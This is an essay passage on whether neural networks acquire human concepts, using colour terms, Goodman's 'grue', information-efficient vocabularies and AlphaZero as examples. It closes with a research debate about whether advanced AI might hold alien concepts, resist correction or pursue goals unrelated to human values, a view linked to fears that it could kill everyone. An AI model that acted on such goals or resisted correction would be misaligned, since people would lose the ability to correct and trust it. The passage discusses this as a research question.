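For photographs, an experiment could settle the question by varying the world and the choice of scenes separately. Researchers could build two simulated worlds with different regularities and photograph each one twice, once with a camera that picks scenes as people do and once with a camera that points at random. If the shared world matters most, networks trained on the same world should resemble each other whichever camera took the pictures. If human selection matters most, networks trained on the human-like camera's pictures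 should share features across both worlds that the other networks lack.

### What text passes on

Language models receive human concepts more directly. Writers often call things green and draw conclusions about green things, but they almost never do either with "grue". Training a network to predict the next word pushes it towards the same habits. This is a mechanical version of Goodman's entrenchment, but a cruder one, because every sentence in the training data affects the network, whether or not its writer was projecting a predicate.

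Training on text probably leads a network to predict that an emerald first found in 2031 will be green. The text mentions thousands of past dates, and people did not change which things they called green on any of them. A network could learn from this the overhypothesis that colour words do not change what they apply to on particular dates, if it groups the future date with the past ones.

Training on text does less to align a model's concepts with human ones on subjects people have written little about. According to *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), models that take both pictures and text name typical colours much as people do but diverge on less typical ones. They converge on 21 common colour terms, whereas studies of people find 11 basic ones. They also give the same colour different names on different objects. This may not be a mistake, because people call hair red when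 they would call a wall of the same colour orange or brown. Changing a model's language component also altered its colour names, independently of how it processed images, which suggests that some of the names came from patterns of wording.

Cases that nobody has described are harder. Before image generators existed, people had no reason to say whether a realistic picture made without a camera was a photograph, and their past uses of the word fit both answers. People decide such questions partly by what they want to use the word for. A network trained only on the earlier text would have extended the word according to its own inductive bias. Its answer might have matched theirs, but the text alone would not have guaranteed that.

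### Naming colours with few words

People can distinguish far more shades than they have everyday words for, so every colour vocabulary discards information. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) argues that a need for efficiency accounts for how languages do this. The theory measures two quantities in bits. Complexity is how much information a word carries about what the speaker has in mind, and accuracy is how much it tells the listener about the colour itself. An efficient vocabulary makes

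complexity − β × accuracy

as small as possible, where β is the value of an extra bit of accuracy.

The World Color Survey used 330 coloured chips to record colour naming in 110 nonindustrial societies. If every chip were equally common and had its own word, the vocabulary's complexity would be about 8.4 bits. With eleven equally common words it would be about 3.5 bits, and with two it would be 1 bit. Since people sometimes confuse neighbouring shades, the benefit of separate words for them doesn't justify the added complexity. Efficient vocabularies therefore group similar colours.

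Artificial agents can develop vocabularies similar to human ones without copying people. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* describes a typical game, in which one network sees a slightly distorted colour and sends a signal, and another has to act on the signal. In similar experiments, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (*A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, 2020) found that agents reached a nearly optimal trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (*Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, 2021) found that their networks' vocabularies were very similar to human languages in their combinations of accuracy and complexity.

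Language models show a similar tendency. In 2025 Nathaniel Imel and Noga Zaslavsky had two of them learn invented colour words with random meanings and pass them on over several generations. The vocabularies became more efficient and more like those of real languages. The models had been trained on a great deal of text about colour, so this is weaker evidence of an independent route to human categories than the games are.

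Chaabouni and colleagues also found that the efficiency depended on discrete signals, such as separate words, rather than a continuous range of sounds or numbers. This limits what the theory implies about a network's internal concepts, because its layers pass continuous numbers to one another. Colour categories may also arise without communication. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* describes categories in a network that never had to name a colour.

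Efficiency does not uniquely favour "green". Many languages have a single word for green and blue, and such a language can be as efficient as English at a lower level of complexity. Linguists call this combined category "grue", but unlike Goodman's "grue", it does not depend on dates. A small calculation shows when pressure to communicate would exclude Goodman's version. Suppose half of all stones are green and half blue, whatever their date, and a listener wants to know a stone's colour.

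| Stones people talk about | Information about colour from "green" or "blue" | Information about colour from "grue" or "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| Only stones observed before t | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Half from before t, and the listener knows which | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Half from before t, and the listener does not know which | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Before t, a community that spoke of grue and bleen would be in the first row, where both vocabularies work equally well. It wouldn't need to remember when anyone found a stone, because every observed stone is an early one. After t, it would have a strong reason to change its vocabulary, because in the last row a grue stone is as likely to be blue as green, which makes the word useless to the listener.

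### Fitting networks to human judgments

Engineers can also train networks to agree with people. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted one vision model to people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, used it to judge many more new triplets, and trained other vision models to match its judgments. The retrained models agreed better with people about both broad and fine distinctions. They also did better on a range of practical tasks and on images unlike their training data.

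The best-known difference between human and machine vision, that people rely more on shape and networks more on texture, has narrowed without such fitting. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a standard network about 22%. In 2023 a much larger vision model from Google reached 87%. Tom Burgert and colleagues argued in 2025 that the original test had overstated the difference. They removed shape and texture from images separately and found that standard networks relied mostly on local shapes, such as the outline of an ear, rather than texture.

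Fitting a network to human judgments has an advantage over waiting for more data, because people can judge imaginary cases. A researcher could describe two green stones, one found today and one in 2031, and a blue stone found in 2031, then ask which is the odd one out. Nearly everyone would choose the blue stone, and she could train a network to do the same before t. The network would then project "green" for the same reason people do, and it would also reproduce any mistakes they make. Beyond the cases people have judged, it would still depend on its own inductive bias, or on the bias of the model used to extend their judgments.

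An AI's concepts can be useful even when they don't match human ones. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that were absent from human chess. They kept those that another network could learn from examples, then tested whether people could learn them too. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then attempted new positions. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players and no comparison group, practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, the study suggests that some concepts differ from ours only because nobody has thought of them yet, and that people can learn them.

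### Familiar or alien concepts

AI safety researchers disagree about how much AI systems' concepts will differ from human ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with him to the natural abstraction hypothesis. By Wentworth's account, Yudkowsky mostly expects AI systems to use concepts fundamentally alien to ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives this a probability of about 10–20%.

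| | If natural abstraction works, as Wentworth expects | If it fails, the view he attributes to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Translating human concepts into the system's own | Possible for most of them, at a manageable length | Extremely long or impossible |
| Getting the system to follow instructions as people mean them | A realistic aim | Breaks down once the system is powerful enough |
| Reading the system's concepts from its internal numbers | A realistic aim | Rough rules that fail in new cases |

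A reply under the essay, evidently by Yudkowsky, is less sweeping. It says an AI might well have recognisable concepts for predicting the natural world, such as electrons. Larger differences would appear in concepts about action, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand" if nothing in its operation corresponded to effort. The reply puts human values in this last group, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. It attributes more of the disagreement, however, to whether engineers can reliably direct a system at a chosen goal even when it has the right concept. Wentworth doubts that they disagree about this, since he does not expect ordinary training to do it reliably either.

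The experiments so far hardly test this disagreement, because they mostly concern pictures, captions, colours and molecules, where both sides expect some overlap. Another commenter argues that human values influence what people do, so a system that predicts people well will need some representation of those values. That seems right, but the commenter also sees little reason to expect the system's own goals to relate to that representation in a way people would like.

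Colour is a partial test, because which mixtures of light look green depends on human eyes. Yet Huh and colleagues found that models trained only on text arrange colours roughly as people do. A concept can therefore depend on human biology and still be learnable from what people write. But people have left a much larger record of what they call green than of what they would value in circumstances nobody has yet faced.
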